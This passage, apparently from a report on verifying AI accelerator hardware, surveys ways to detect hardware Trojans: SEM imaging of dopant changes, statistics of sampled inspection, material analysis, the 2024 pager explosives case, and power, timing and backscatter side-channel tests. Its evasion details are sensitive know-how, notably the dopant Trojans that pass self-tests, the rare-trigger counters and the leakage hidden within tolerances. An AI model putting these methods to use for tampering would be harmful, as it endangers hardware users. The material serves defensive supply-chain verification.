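A foundry could also tamper with the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without changing the shape of any part of the chip. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) altered only the dopants of a few transistors in a design and left all of its wiring unchanged. They first presented the work in 2013.

One example was a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such numbers as secret keys, and the original produces 128 unpredictable bits at a time. In the altered version, only 32 of those bits were unpredictable to the attacker, so a computer could easily try all of the roughly four billion possibilities. The output still passed the standard statistical tests for randomness, and the change was designed to pass the generator's self-test too. In a second example,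 a circuit built to resist eavesdropping leaked its key through its power use.

Becker and colleagues argued that optical inspection would not find such changes. They acknowledged that a special set-up might identify the dopants, but thought it impractical for a chip with millions of small transistors.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues replied a few months later, in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), that an ordinary scanning electron microscope (SEM) can detect differences in doping. Their 180 nm test chip contained cells that differed only in doping, a technique some designers use to stop others from copying their circuits. They polished the chip down to the contacts, the metal plugs that touch the transistors, and the contacts differed in brightness under the SEM.

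Sugawara and colleagues explain in their slides why a contact's brightness depends on doping. At the right beam strength, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged. The charge pulls some of the escaping electrons back, and the spot looks darker. If the contact connects to a large conducting region, electrons flow in from there and cancel the charge, so the spot stays bright. The doping determines how large that region is. A transistor's doping and that of the silicon around it can combine in four ways, and each combination had its own shade.

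Separating all four takes about four times the magnification used for a metal layer, and so up to 16 times as many pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that one small encryption circuit needs 77 pictures at the lower magnification, so it could need over 1,200 at the higher one. They expect the number of pictures per gate to stay about the same on newer nodes. If it does, an accelerator with a hundred billion transistors, at four transistors per gate, would need roughly two billion pictures, which would take 65 years at one picture per second.

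Imaging can therefore reveal doping changes in principle, but it mostly hasn't been shown to be practical. An inspector who suspects a particular circuit, such as the random number generator, could check its doping with a manageable number of pictures. Doping differences can also be visible from the back of the chip. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* shows them across an area 800 µm wide on an Opteron, an older server processor. Dorschel and colleagues say that pictures sensitive to doping might distinguish some of their look-alike cells, but they too expect high costs for a whole die.

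### From one destroyed chip to the rest of the batch

A chip that has been taken apart cannot be installed, so examining it is useful only for what it implies about other chips. What it implies depends on how an attacker would have tampered with them.

A single sample can in principle reveal a change in the masks, but the inspector has to be sure that the other chips were made with the same masks. A foundry can have several mask sets for one product, and the buyer can't tell from the package which set it used. A change to the process recipe, including the doping, could also affect only one group of wafers.

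Examining a second chip from the same masks helps catch changes that were missed because of random problems such as dust, which falls in different places on different chips. If each inspection missed half of the changes for such reasons, two inspections together would miss a quarter of them and five would miss about 3%. Repeated inspection doesn't help with a look-alike cell, because it looks the same on every chip, and a laboratory could take apart a hundred chips and miss it each time.

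If someone swapped chips after manufacture, the chance of finding one depends on how many are examined. Vashistha and colleagues give the example of a government that orders 1,000 chips and has 80 examined, a sample size taken from an industrial quality control standard. They write that if all 80 are clean, one can claim with 95% confidence that the remaining 920 are free of Trojans.

Finding no tampering in a sample of 80 chips doesn't show that the other 920 in a batch of 1,000 are clean. If exactly one of the 1,000 is tampered with, the chance that it is among the 80 is 8%, so in 92% of cases the sample is clean and the Trojan goes into service. Finding 80 clean chips shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 36 of the 1,000 were tampered with, assuming that the microscope never misses anything. (The formulas come later, with inspection before first use.) That may be good enough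 for a buyer worried about faulty parts, but not for one worried about an attacker who needs only one altered chip.

Imaging is also slow. Eighty chips like the 28 nm one would take one microscope 120 days, and 80 accelerators, at the same pace per square millimetre, would take about 270 years. Destructive inspection of large chips therefore makes sense for finding changes in the masks, where one or a few samples can be enough, but hardly at all for finding individual swapped chips.

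Before taking a chip apart, a laboratory can measure its power use and other electrical behaviour. If the chip turns out to be clean, those measurements become a golden reference for testing the chips that remain intact. But Becker and colleagues point out that if inspectors can't see a doping change, they can't certify a clean chip to compare the others with.

### Who holds the layout file?

The chip designer and the foundry both hold the layout file, but the inspector needs to compare the chip with the designer's copy because the foundry's may have been altered. Dorschel and colleagues consider an attacker who changes the file on its way to the foundry or in the foundry's storage, which one person with access could do without the rest of the factory knowing. The foundry's copy would then match the tampered chip.

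An honest foundry also changes the layout. Vashistha and colleagues explain that it may reroute wires, add or remove contacts, and move or resize cells so that more of the chips work. These changes would all show up as differences. Vashistha and colleagues assume that the foundry will tell the designer about them, so the inspector has to rely on explanations from the company under suspicion. The designer should at least ask for a list of the changes before the inspection, because a foundry asked afterwards could pass off tampering as a routine change.

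A chip company may be able to let a trusted laboratory check its chips without handing over the full design. The files that Puschner and colleagues released contain only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label for its type, and cover only the part of the chip built from standard cells. These files were enough for Dorschel and colleagues to repeat the search, and a company could give the laboratory a similar one. The laboratory could still learn something about the design by combining the file with its own pictures, and memory blocks would need a separate check.

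Without any file, a laboratory can still compare copies of the same cell within one chip, or compare two chips with each other. But comparing chips can't reveal a change in the masks, the kind of change that destructive inspection is best at finding. The chip company is therefore much better placed than its customers to do this work. It has the file, it can spare the samples, and one inspection of a set of masks would serve every buyer of the chips made with them.

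## What does material analysis reveal?

Material analysis identifies what a part is made of, while the images described so far mostly show its shape. It can reveal a chip with the wrong metal on its pins, or a label that someone has sanded off and reprinted. The SL5 draft calls for material analysis without naming a method. The main candidate methods reach different depths, from a micrometre of metal to several millimetres of plastic.

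### Elements near the surface

X-ray fluorescence (XRF) identifies chemical elements. An X-ray from the instrument knocks an electron out of an atom's inner shell, and an electron from further out drops into the gap. The atom gives off the difference in energy as a new X-ray. *Advances in Measurement and Simulation Methods of Thin Liquid Film Corrosion* explains that each element emits X-rays at its own set of energies, and that the intensity of these X-rays shows how much of the element is present.

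The depth of analysis depends on how far the emitted X-rays can travel before the material absorbs them. Copper's strongest line is at 8 keV, and according to NIST's attenuation tables, half of those X-rays are lost within about 15 µm of copper or 46 µm of silicon. Heavier elements emit more penetrating X-rays, so tin can be detected through a thin plastic package, but not through a copper lid.

A typical use of X-ray fluorescence (XRF) is to check the finish on a chip's pins. XRF can verify that the finish matches the component's marking, according to RF Essentials, a reference site for radio engineers. If a chip is marked lead-free but its pins carry tin-lead solder, someone has probably relabelled it or re-coated the pins. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by X-Ray Fluorescence* (2022) is meant for loose parts or parts removed from a board, so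 it suits a board maker's incoming stock better than a finished server.

A scanning electron microscope can do a similar analysis with electrons, called energy-dispersive X-ray analysis. Its beam covers a far smaller spot, so an inspector can check a single solder bump or bond wire. A common estimate of how far the electrons penetrate, in micrometres, is

*R* = 0.0276 · *A* · *E*^1.67 / (*Z*^0.89 · *ρ*),

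where *E* is the beam energy in keV, *A* the atomic weight, *Z* the atomic number and *ρ* the density in g/cm³. At 20 keV this gives about 1.5 µm in copper and 5 µm in silicon. Anything deeper has to be exposed first, and the sample has to fit in the microscope's vacuum chamber.

### Plastics and coatings

Infrared spectroscopy identifies molecules by the infrared light they absorb. Chemical bonds absorb light at the frequencies at which they vibrate, which gives each plastic a recognisable spectrum. Raman spectroscopy measures the same vibrations by shining a laser on the sample and recording small shifts in the colour of the scattered light.

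Both can in principle detect a different moulding compound (the black resin around many chips) or the fresh coating that a counterfeiter applies after sanding off the old lettering. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Fourier Transform Infrared Spectroscopy* mainly covers wavelengths from 2.5 to 25 µm and includes computerised matching of spectra with pass/fail criteria.

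Chip packages are difficult to analyse with infrared or Raman spectroscopy. In *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, Xi, Khan and colleagues explain that the usual infrared method presses a tip against the surface and needs perfect contact, which hard, rough resin prevents. Even with good contact, it reaches only a micrometre or two. A contactless version also collects light from just below the surface, but the roughness and the silica particles in the resin scatter the signal. They consider Raman spectroscopy unreliable for this purpose because the resin glows under the laser. SAE's standard nevertheless has a part on Raman spectroscopy, which may work better on inks and coatings.

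All of these comparisons need a genuine part as the golden reference. Xi and colleagues write that even with one, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from noise, a counterfeit or a malicious change.

Material analysis is also well suited to detecting sabotage of the resin around a chip's die. The resin has to be runny enough to fill micrometre-sized gaps. With little specialist knowledge, someone at the packaging plant could alter the recipe so that the resin fills these gaps unevenly and the chip becomes less reliable. Thermogravimetric analysis, which heats a sample and tracks its weight, could reveal too much or too little silica, but it destroys the sample.

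### Gaps and layers inside a package

In acoustic microscopy, a transducer sends a short ultrasound pulse through a liquid into the chip, and part of the pulse bounces back wherever the material changes. According to *Reliability studies of electronic components for the operation at cryogenic temperature* (2019), the timing and strength of the echoes carry information about the materials along the path, and scanning the transducer across the chip builds an image at a chosen depth. The depth of a boundary is half the echo's delay times the speed of sound.

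The share of the energy that a boundary reflects is

((*Z*₂ − *Z*₁) / (*Z*₂ + *Z*₁))²,

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the acoustic impedances of the two materials (density times the speed of sound). A boundary between resin and silicon reflects roughly a quarter. A boundary with air reflects practically everything, so even a very thin gap stands out. If someone lifted a lid and glued it back, trapped bubbles or a patchy seal could give it away. So could layers that came apart when a recycler heated an old board to remove its chips. Honest factories also leave some bubbles, which is another reason to have a genuine part for comparison.

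Xi and colleagues say acoustic microscopy can resolve features several micrometres across and scan a centimetre-sized chip in minutes. But the chip has to be immersed in liquid, which might damage it, and the high frequencies that give the finest images don't penetrate far.

Acoustic microscopy has difficulty distinguishing the thin dies stacked in high-bandwidth memory. Sound crosses a silicon die 50 µm thick and returns in about 12 nanoseconds. A pulse of one or two cycles at 100 MHz lasts 10 to 20 nanoseconds, so the echoes from the top and bottom of the die overlap. A higher frequency would separate them but might not reach the lower dies. Acoustic microscopy is therefore better for checking whether someone has disturbed the package than for counting the dies in the stack.

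### Terahertz imaging

Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, pass through plastic and reflect off metal. An instrument can send short terahertz pulses and time their reflections, much as an acoustic microscope does with sound, but without needing a liquid to carry the pulses.

Ryu, Son and colleagues (2025) tested terahertz imaging on goods from online shops in *Authentication of Counterfeit Electronics Using Rapid THz Time-of-Flight Imaging*. One portable drive, which cost $20 to $30, supposedly held 2 terabytes but delivered about 50 gigabytes. It looked like a genuine SanDisk drive, but the terahertz image showed a plainly different interior. They also distinguished two USB hubs by the size of their controller chips, which was 8 by 8 mm in one and 4 by 10 mm in the other.

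The images had a resolution of 1 mm across the surface and reached more than 5 mm deep. At the top speed of 100 pixels per second, an image the size of the drive's would take four minutes. Finer detail requires a detector very close to the sample. *Non-invasive, near-field terahertz imaging of hidden objects using a single pixel detector* (2015) shows a circuit board imaged through 115 µm of silicon at a resolution of about 100 µm.

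Terahertz pulses can also test the resin itself. Genuine and counterfeit packages slow the pulse by different amounts, according to *Enhancing counterfeit detection of integrated circuits through machine learning-assisted THz-TDS analysis* (Xi, Varshney and colleagues, 2024).

Terahertz waves can't reach much of an AI server's interior because the case, heat sinks, package lids and copper planes all reflect them. They work better on a plastic-cased plug or a small resin-covered chip. X-rays show the same objects in finer detail, so the main reason to prefer terahertz waves is that they don't expose flash memory to ionizing radiation.

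### The methods side by side

SAE International's AS6171, the counterfeit-detection standard mentioned earlier, covers most of these methods in separate parts. The part numbers below are from Heinichen's *SAE AS6171*, which listed them when the standard was first published in 2016.

| Method | What it measures | How deep it reaches | A sign it can find | Part of AS6171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray fluorescence | Elements | Tens of micrometres for copper, more for tin | Wrong finish on the pins | /3 |
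| Energy-dispersive analysis | Elements in a tiny spot | 1 to 5 µm | Wrong metal in a bump or wire | None of its own |
| Infrared spectroscopy | Molecules | A micrometre or two with a contact tip | Different moulding compound | /9 |
| Raman spectroscopy | Molecules | Mostly the surface | Unfamiliar ink or coating | /8 |
| Thermogravimetric analysis | Weight lost on heating | The whole sample, which it destroys | Different resin recipe | /10 |
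| Acoustic microscopy | Boundaries and gaps | Less at higher frequencies | Reopened package | /6 |
| Terahertz imaging | Boundaries, and the speed of the pulse | Millimetres of plastic, no metal | Wrong chip in a sealed case | None |

Part /2, SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by External Visual Inspection*, deals more directly with resurfaced labels. It includes tests for remarking and an examination of surface texture under an electron microscope.

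Measured detection rates are scarce. Ryu and colleagues compared individual products, which can't yield a rate. Akter, Siddiquee and colleagues (2022) used a chip's transistors as terahertz detectors and had software compare the chip's response with a trusted one. The software distinguished original from damaged chips with up to 98% accuracy. This is promising, but detecting damage is different from detecting a Trojan designed to be inconspicuous, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors were missed chips and how many were false alarms.

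### Why counterfeits show up and Trojans don't

SAE International's XRF procedure is based on the expectation that counterfeits "are likely to have some level of material difference" from genuine parts. This is reasonable, because counterfeiters buy cheaper resin, re-coat old pins or paint over labels, and each step leaves a material the original maker didn't use. Opening and resealing a package does the same.

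A foundry that adds a Trojan uses the silicon, copper and insulation already on its production line, so the Trojan contains no unfamiliar material. The quantities don't help either. Xi and colleagues cite a backdoor that Samuel King and colleagues designed in 2008 using 1,341 extra gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about one in 19 million of the transistors on an accelerator with a hundred billion. No measurement of the chip's overall composition would notice the difference. (Altered doping does change the material, but in traces that only the electron-microscope methods described earlier have a realistic chance of finding.)

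An implant on a board is harder to identify by its materials. Its resin and solder may differ from those of neighbouring parts, but a server board already has parts from dozens of suppliers, so an unusual material means little unless the inspector knows what belongs in that exact spot. With that knowledge, the inspector would already have seen the extra part in a photograph.

SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) notes that its tests may catch malicious tampering but that the standard "is not designed specifically for this purpose", and that no amount of testing can confirm a part as authentic. It also doesn't apply to parts that come directly from a trustworthy authorised supplier with a traceable history. Most new accelerators in a large data centre should fall into that category, so the standard is better suited to spare parts from brokers.

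Operators would mostly test samples, since the more effective physical tests are often destructive (*Silicon Dating*, 2020). Thummala and colleagues say laboratories usually reserve such methods for small samples, risky batches and parts that another test has flagged.

### The pagers of September 2024

The pagers that exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024 contained a foreign material that the reported checks missed. *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters article republished by Dawn, described the device a month later. According to a Lebanese source and photographs of a dismantled battery, a thin sheet with six grams of the plastic explosive PETN lay between two battery cells. The detonator was a strip of flammable material that contained no metal, so X-rays didn't reveal it. A plastic sleeve and a matchbox-sized metal casing enclosed the assembly.

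When the pagers arrived in February, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners to see whether they would set off an alarm, and nobody reported anything suspicious. An earlier Reuters article, published in Dawn as *Hezbollah handed out pagers hours before blasts, even after checks* (2024), describes this as part of a routine sweep of equipment and says the checks began in 2022. It gives the amount of explosive as up to three grams. Its sources did not name the airports or the type of scanner.

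It is also unclear how closely anyone inspected the inside of the pagers. Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* quotes a press account in which Israeli officials believed that Hezbollah had taken some pagers apart and might have X-rayed them. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (Sarker, Das and colleagues, 2025) explains why CT scans and swabs for explosive traces failed to find the charge. The physics is plausible, but Reuters mentions neither test, so the paper explains why such tests might have failed but is not evidence that anyone ran them.

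The known facts are consistent with the limits of ordinary X-ray imaging. PETN consists of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and absorbs X-rays much as plastic does. CT would have shown the layers more clearly, but a researcher quoted by NVIDIA points out that standard CT responds to average density and composition, not to the arrangement of atoms that distinguishes harmless plastic from plastic explosive. Hezbollah also lacked a golden reference, a genuine battery to compare with, because the model didn't exist on the market.

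Several of the material tests would have done no better on a closed battery. X-ray fluorescence detects elements this light poorly, and the metal casing would have blocked their faint X-rays anyway. Sarker and colleagues suggest terahertz imaging because PETN absorbs particular terahertz frequencies, but the same casing would have reflected the waves. They also propose neutrons, which pass through metal and respond to hydrogen and nitrogen, but producing them usually requires a reactor or an accelerator.

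A newer X-ray method might have worked. It measures how a material's fine texture scatters the beam and uses software trained to recognise the pattern. MIT Technology Review's *A new x-ray technique for detecting explosives could also identify tumors* (2022) reports that the method identified the explosives in every laboratory test, although the researchers didn't expect such accuracy under realistic conditions.

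A simpler material test, and the most promising one, was to cut open one battery and take an infrared or Raman spectrum of the white sheet inside. PETN has a well-known spectrum, so inspectors would not have needed a genuine battery for comparison. One sample could have been enough if the whole batch had the same design. But someone had to be suspicious enough to cut open a battery, and its low capacity was a reason for suspicion. By the figures that Sarker and colleagues cite, the battery held 2.22 watt-hours, when one of its weight should have held about 8.75. Dawn reports that Hezbollah noticed the batteries draining too fast but did not treat it as a serious security concern.

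Israel apparently feared a closer inspection of the pagers. According to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, Israel learned on 11 September that some devices had gone to Iran for examination, and it set off the pagers six days later. Prime Minister Netanyahu said Israel also bombed a scanner that Iran meant to send to Lebanon, according to Ynetnews' *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*. Nobody has said what the scanner was or whether it would have found the explosive.

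### Verdicts on the five kinds of change

Material analysis is mostly poor at detecting tampering in servers, except where someone has substituted or reopened a part. A circuit that steals data can be made of the same materials as the circuits beside it, whereas an explosive hidden in a battery has to be a different substance from the battery.

| Change | Would material analysis reveal it? | What would defeat it |
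|---|---|---|
| Component added to a board | Seldom; terahertz imaging can show its outline behind plastic | Ordinary commercial materials, or metal in the way |
| Component substituted | Likely for a recycled, relabelled or cheaply copied part, given a genuine one to compare | A part from the original factory, or a copy in the same materials |
| Board wiring altered | Seldom; a later repair may leave different solder or resin on the surface | Making the change during board manufacture, with the same copper |
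| Something added inside a package | Possible if someone reopened the package, mainly with acoustic microscopy | Adding it at the packaging plant before the package is sealed |
| Circuitry altered on the die | No | Nothing more than using the foundry's normal materials |

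## What can electrical testing reveal?

Electrical tests show how a part behaves, whereas X-rays, microscopes and material analysis show what it looks like or what it is made of. A technician applies voltages or signals, or runs programs, and measures the response. Factories already run the simpler tests on every chip and board. But engineers designed those tests to find faults, and a chip with a well-designed Trojan can pass them because it still works normally.

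### Ordinary factory tests

A continuity test checks that current flows between points that copper should connect, and nowhere else. It finds cut tracks and short circuits, but an implant can pass it. In Trammell Hudson's demonstration against a server's management controller, mentioned earlier, the implant replaced a resistor on the line to the controller's firmware memory. According to Harrison and colleagues, it monitors the bits going past and breaks the connection at critical moments, which turns ones into zeros. At any other time, a tester would find a normal connection.

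Boundary scan relies on small test circuits that chipmakers build behind the pins. The tester sets a pin on one chip and reads the pin on another chip that should be connected to it. This works even for solder balls that no probe can reach. The tester can often read an identification code from each chip too, which may reveal a wrong part. These checks don't detect a device that only reads the signals on a track, because it changes neither the connections nor the codes.

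Parametric tests measure electrical properties, such as supply current or the highest clock speed at which the chip works. Functional tests feed in data and compare the output with the right answer.

Electronics buyers use such measurements to detect counterfeits. SAE International's *Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Electrical Test Methods* (2022), part /7 of the AS6171 standard, sets out several levels of electrical testing and minimum requirements for laboratories. It also specifies burn-in (running a part under stress to bring out early failures) and temperature cycling for active devices such as chips. These are sensible checks for chips relabelled as a higher grade, which may fail at the temperatures or speeds on their new labels. Recycled chips are harder to identify. Thummala and colleagues point out that a worn chip can give the same readings as a genuine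 one that has aged, and that buyers of commercial parts often struggle to get good reference data.

### Why a rare trigger passes

A functional test reveals a Trojan only if the Trojan does something during the test. One research example, T1800, activates when the 128-bit input of an encryption circuit matches one particular value. Because there are 2¹²⁸ possible values, a tester who tried a billion random inputs per second would need about 10²² years on average to find the right one.

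Attackers can make the trigger fire even more rarely by adding a counter. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) describes a trigger with a *k*-bit counter, which activates the Trojan only after the same rare event has happened 2ᵏ times. With 32 bits, a tester would have to produce the event by chance about four billion times. The paper also notes that functional tests can't detect a Trojan that does its harm without changing the chip's outputs, for example by leaking a key by radio.

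Some Trojans need no trigger because their effect stays within normal tolerances. *Silicon Demonstration Of Hardware Trojan Design And Detection In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* reports measurements on 40 chips made by the foundry TSMC. Two Trojans leaked the chip's encryption key through its radio transmitter. Their designers hid the effect within the margins that the specification allows for manufacturing variation, so production tests could not detect them. The chips used a very old 350 nm process, but evidence from manufactured silicon is rare. Most of the experiments below used simulations or reprogrammable chips.

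### Variation between good chips

Even if a Trojan never acts during the test, its transistors draw a little current and its wires slightly slow neighbouring signals. An inspector can look for these side effects, but this is difficult because no two good chips are identical. Doping, wire thickness and transistor size all vary a little in manufacture.

Suppose the inspector measures leakage current, which transistors pass even when they are idle. It varies between good chips with a standard deviation *σ* of 5%, and the Trojan adds Δ = 0.1%. If the variation follows a bell curve, the detection rate is

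*D* = 1 − Φ(*z* − Δ/*σ*),

where *z* is the alarm threshold in standard deviations above the average, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. A false alarm rate of 1% puts *z* at 2.33. Since Δ/*σ* is only 0.02, the detection rate comes to 1.05%, so the test flags infected chips hardly more often than good ones. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the variation is in the chips, not the instrument.

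Measuring a smaller part of the chip makes the Trojan easier to detect. If the chip has 100 equal regions and the inspector can measure one alone, the Trojan adds 10% to the current in its region.

| What the inspector measures | Variation between good chips | Trojan's addition | Detection rate at 1% false alarms per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| The one region that holds the Trojan | 5% | 10% | 37% |
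| All 100 regions, each judged separately | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| All 100 regions, each compared with its neighbours | 2% (assumed) | 10% | 90% |

The 37% detection rate in the second row applies only if the inspector knows which region to test. Testing all 100 regions at the same threshold would falsely flag 63% of good chips, if the regions vary independently. Lowering that false alarm rate to 1% requires a much stricter threshold, which reduces the detection rate to 5%.

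The last row is more promising because much of the variation affects the whole chip. If a chip leaks more than average, most of its regions do too, so comparing each region with its neighbours cancels the variation they share. How much cancels depends on the chip, and the 2% in the table is only an illustration. Real leakage can also vary by far more than 5%, which would worsen the results in every row.

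### Fingerprints from power and delay

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues turned such side effects into a general method in *Trojan Detection Using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). The golden reference is a recording of the power that a few chips draw during a fixed computation. A laboratory then takes those chips apart and confirms that they are genuine.

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a chip's power use can reveal a Trojan. They simulated RSA encryption circuits containing Trojans between 1.4% and 0.01% of the circuit's size. According to Jin and Makris, comparing the power directly was not enough, so Agrawal's team used a statistical technique (the Karhunen-Loève expansion) to separate random differences between chips from the pattern over time. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the method could detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the surrounding circuit. They warned that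 finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design.

For an accelerator with a hundred billion transistors, a detection limit four orders of magnitude below the chip's size is ten million transistors, enough for a whole hidden processor. The 1,341-gate backdoor mentioned under material analysis would be some 2,000 times too small to find. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives the same general limit for side-channel methods and concludes that the doping Trojans described earlier, which change four of the 32 transistors in each of a few storage circuits, fall below it.

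More recent work replaces the statistics with machine learning, but small Trojans are still hard to detect. In *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026) trained a model on power recordings from circuits without Trojans. The model predicts the next reading from the previous 50, and large errors count as a sign of tampering. The recordings came from two boards, each with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

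To find the smallest disturbance the model could detect, they added random noise to clean recordings in place of a dormant Trojan.

| Size of the disturbance, as a share of peak power | Accuracy for dormant Trojans |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55.7% |
| 2% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 80.2% |
| 4% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 92.2% |

If half the samples were clean, guessing would score 50%, so the result at 1% is close to useless. Senevirathne and colleagues say that a Trojan drawing less than 3% of peak power may escape detection. They report accuracy, which combines missed Trojans with false alarms, so neither rate is clear. The noise they use to simulate a Trojan is also probably easier to detect than a real one, because a model that predicts the next reading is bound to do badly on random noise, while a real Trojan may draw power in a regular pattern. They acknowledge that real Trojans may look different.

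Timing measurements are more local. Each path, or chain of gates that a signal passes through, has its own delay. A tester can measure this delay by raising the clock speed until the result arrives too late. A Trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip can add a noticeable delay to the one path it touches.

Jin and Makris tested this on a simulated circuit for the older encryption standard DES, with about 3,100 gates. They created 990 clean chips and 800 with Trojans, and varied the gate delays by up to ±7.5% to imitate manufacturing variation. They took 10,432 delay measurements from each chip. Software reduced these to 64 three-dimensional plots, drew the boundary of the clean chips in each, and flagged any chip that lay far outside.

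The method detected all 600 chips with a four-gate Trojan, which took up 0.13% of the circuit, but only 36% of the 200 chips with a 24-gate Trojan. The larger Trojan was harder to detect because it only read a signal, while the smaller one added a gate to the signal's path. An attacker can often steal data with a Trojan that only reads signals.

The experiment used all 990 clean chips to draw the boundaries, so none were left to measure a false alarm rate. The simulation also varied each type of gate only once per chip, so gates of the same type on a chip all had the same deviation. On a real chip they would also differ from each other, which makes small delays harder to spot.

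This approach needs chips that a laboratory has confirmed as clean. *LASCA* describes an alternative that trains a neural network to relate the designer's timing calculations to the delays measured on the finished chip. In simulation, it detected close to 90% of Trojans without a trusted chip. A data centre would still need the designer's timing calculations, which chip companies don't normally give customers.

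### Radio reflections from a working chip

Power measurements blur fast events because on-chip capacitors smooth out the supply current. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) avoided this by aiming a radio signal at the chip and recording the reflection.

A logic gate connects its output either to the supply or to ground, through different transistors. The two states have slightly different impedances (impedance is resistance generalised to alternating current), so the chip reflects radio waves a little differently each time its gates switch. A dormant Trojan shows up in these reflections because its trigger has to stay active. The trigger's gates switch as the signals they monitor change, and its wires load the original circuit.

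The researchers sent a 3.031 GHz signal from a small probe next to an FPGA running AES, today's standard encryption method. The chip's clock ran at 20 MHz, so its activity appeared in the reflected signal at 20 MHz intervals from the transmitted frequency. They measured the signal strength at the first 35 intervals and divided each value by the one before. Moving the probe slightly changes all the values by the same factor, which the division cancels. If the differences between these ratios and those of a clean chip added up to more than a set threshold, the software reported a Trojan.

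The researchers trained the software on one board and tested it on nine others, measuring each design 20 times on each board. The software detected the dormant Trojan in all 540 measurements of designs that contained one and raised no false alarms in 180 measurements of a clean design. They then repeated the experiment using the chip's own radio emissions instead of a reflection. With emissions, the software could detect a dormant Trojan in only 15% of measurements without raising false alarms. Detecting it in every measurement meant also flagging half of the clean ones.

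This is the best result for a dormant Trojan in these experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues made detection fairly hard. They laid out the circuit with the Trojan first and then removed it to get the clean version, so the Trojan sat where an attacker would want it. Moving the trigger further away made detection easier because the trigger then needed longer wires.

However, the Trojans were large compared with what a foundry could hide in a modern chip. The trigger of T1800 took up 0.27% of the circuit. The software still found it every time at half that size, but was significantly less accurate at 0.08%. The size of the payload made little difference because the payload does nothing until it is triggered. Nine boards is also a small sample. Zero false alarms in 180 measurements would imply a rate below 2% if the measurements were independent, but if each board tends to give the same answer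 every time, nine clean boards are compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

A follow-up study, *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020), tested 100 FPGA boards without a trusted chip for comparison. The researchers loaded the boards at random with clean or infected circuits, and software sorted them into groups by their reflections. It grouped every board correctly for nine dormant Trojans in three circuits, and still did so when the researchers shrank the trigger to 0.19% of the circuit.

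Sorting doesn't show which group is clean, so a laboratory then takes apart one chip from each group. This would make destructive inspection far more useful, because the result for one chip would apply to every chip in its group instead of only to those made from the same masks. If a foundry had altered every chip, they would all fall into one group, and the chip taken apart would still contain the Trojan. But the method works only if the sorting is accurate, and nobody has shown that it would be for a Trojan a thousand times smaller.

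### Thummala's test on a microcontroller

Thummala and colleagues designed their power test as a quick check between functional testing and forensic laboratory analysis. They tested it on an Atmel XMEGA, a small microcontroller of the kind that polls sensors or enforces safety limits alongside a larger processor. They argue that such chips escape scrutiny even though they can bring down the whole system.

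The microcontroller encrypted 16-byte blocks with AES while a ChipWhisperer-Lite, an inexpensive power-measurement board, measured the voltage across a small resistor in the supply line. This voltage is proportional to the current. Each encryption produced one recording, or trace, of 3,000 readings.

The model was a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces fake traces, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. After 400 rounds of training on 1,600 traces from the correct firmware, the researchers kept only the second network and used its score to measure how unusual a trace was. They set the alarm thresholds with another 400 good traces. They used no tampered traces in training, which suits a real inspection, where inspectors don't know what the attacker did.

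They then loaded firmware with four malicious changes, first all together and then one at a time.

| Change to the firmware | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra computation when the first input byte has a certain value | 100% | 100% |
| One flipped bit in each encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Delay loop after the encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
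| Hidden command that returns a secret | 0% | 0% |

The hidden command served as a control. The test never used that command, so its code never ran and had no effect on the power. This is another example of the rare-trigger problem, because the method covers only code that runs during the test.

Even so, the zeros are odd, because a test that can't tell the difference should still flag about 1% and 5% of the tampered traces by chance. The paper describes the result as "chance-level", but its table gives an AUC of 0.000. The AUC is the probability that a tampered trace scores as more unusual than a good one, so guessing would give 0.5. An AUC of zero means that practically every trace with the hidden command looked more normal than the good ones. Either the table contains an error or something other than tampering differed between the recordings. In the second case, the same difference may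 have inflated the good results too.

Two of the other results also need careful interpretation. If the inputs were random, the extra computation would have run in only one trace out of 256, so a detection rate of 100% suggests that the inputs were chosen to trigger it or that the added check itself changed the power consumption. The flipped bit was the hardest of the three active changes for the model to detect, but an ordinary functional test would catch it most easily because it makes the encrypted output wrong.

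All four changes were in firmware. Thummala and colleagues call the first one a hardware Trojan, but it changed no circuit. All the traces also came from one microcontroller in one session, so the experiment did not include the variation between chips that makes the test fail in the worked example above. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs trials on more devices and in more sessions.

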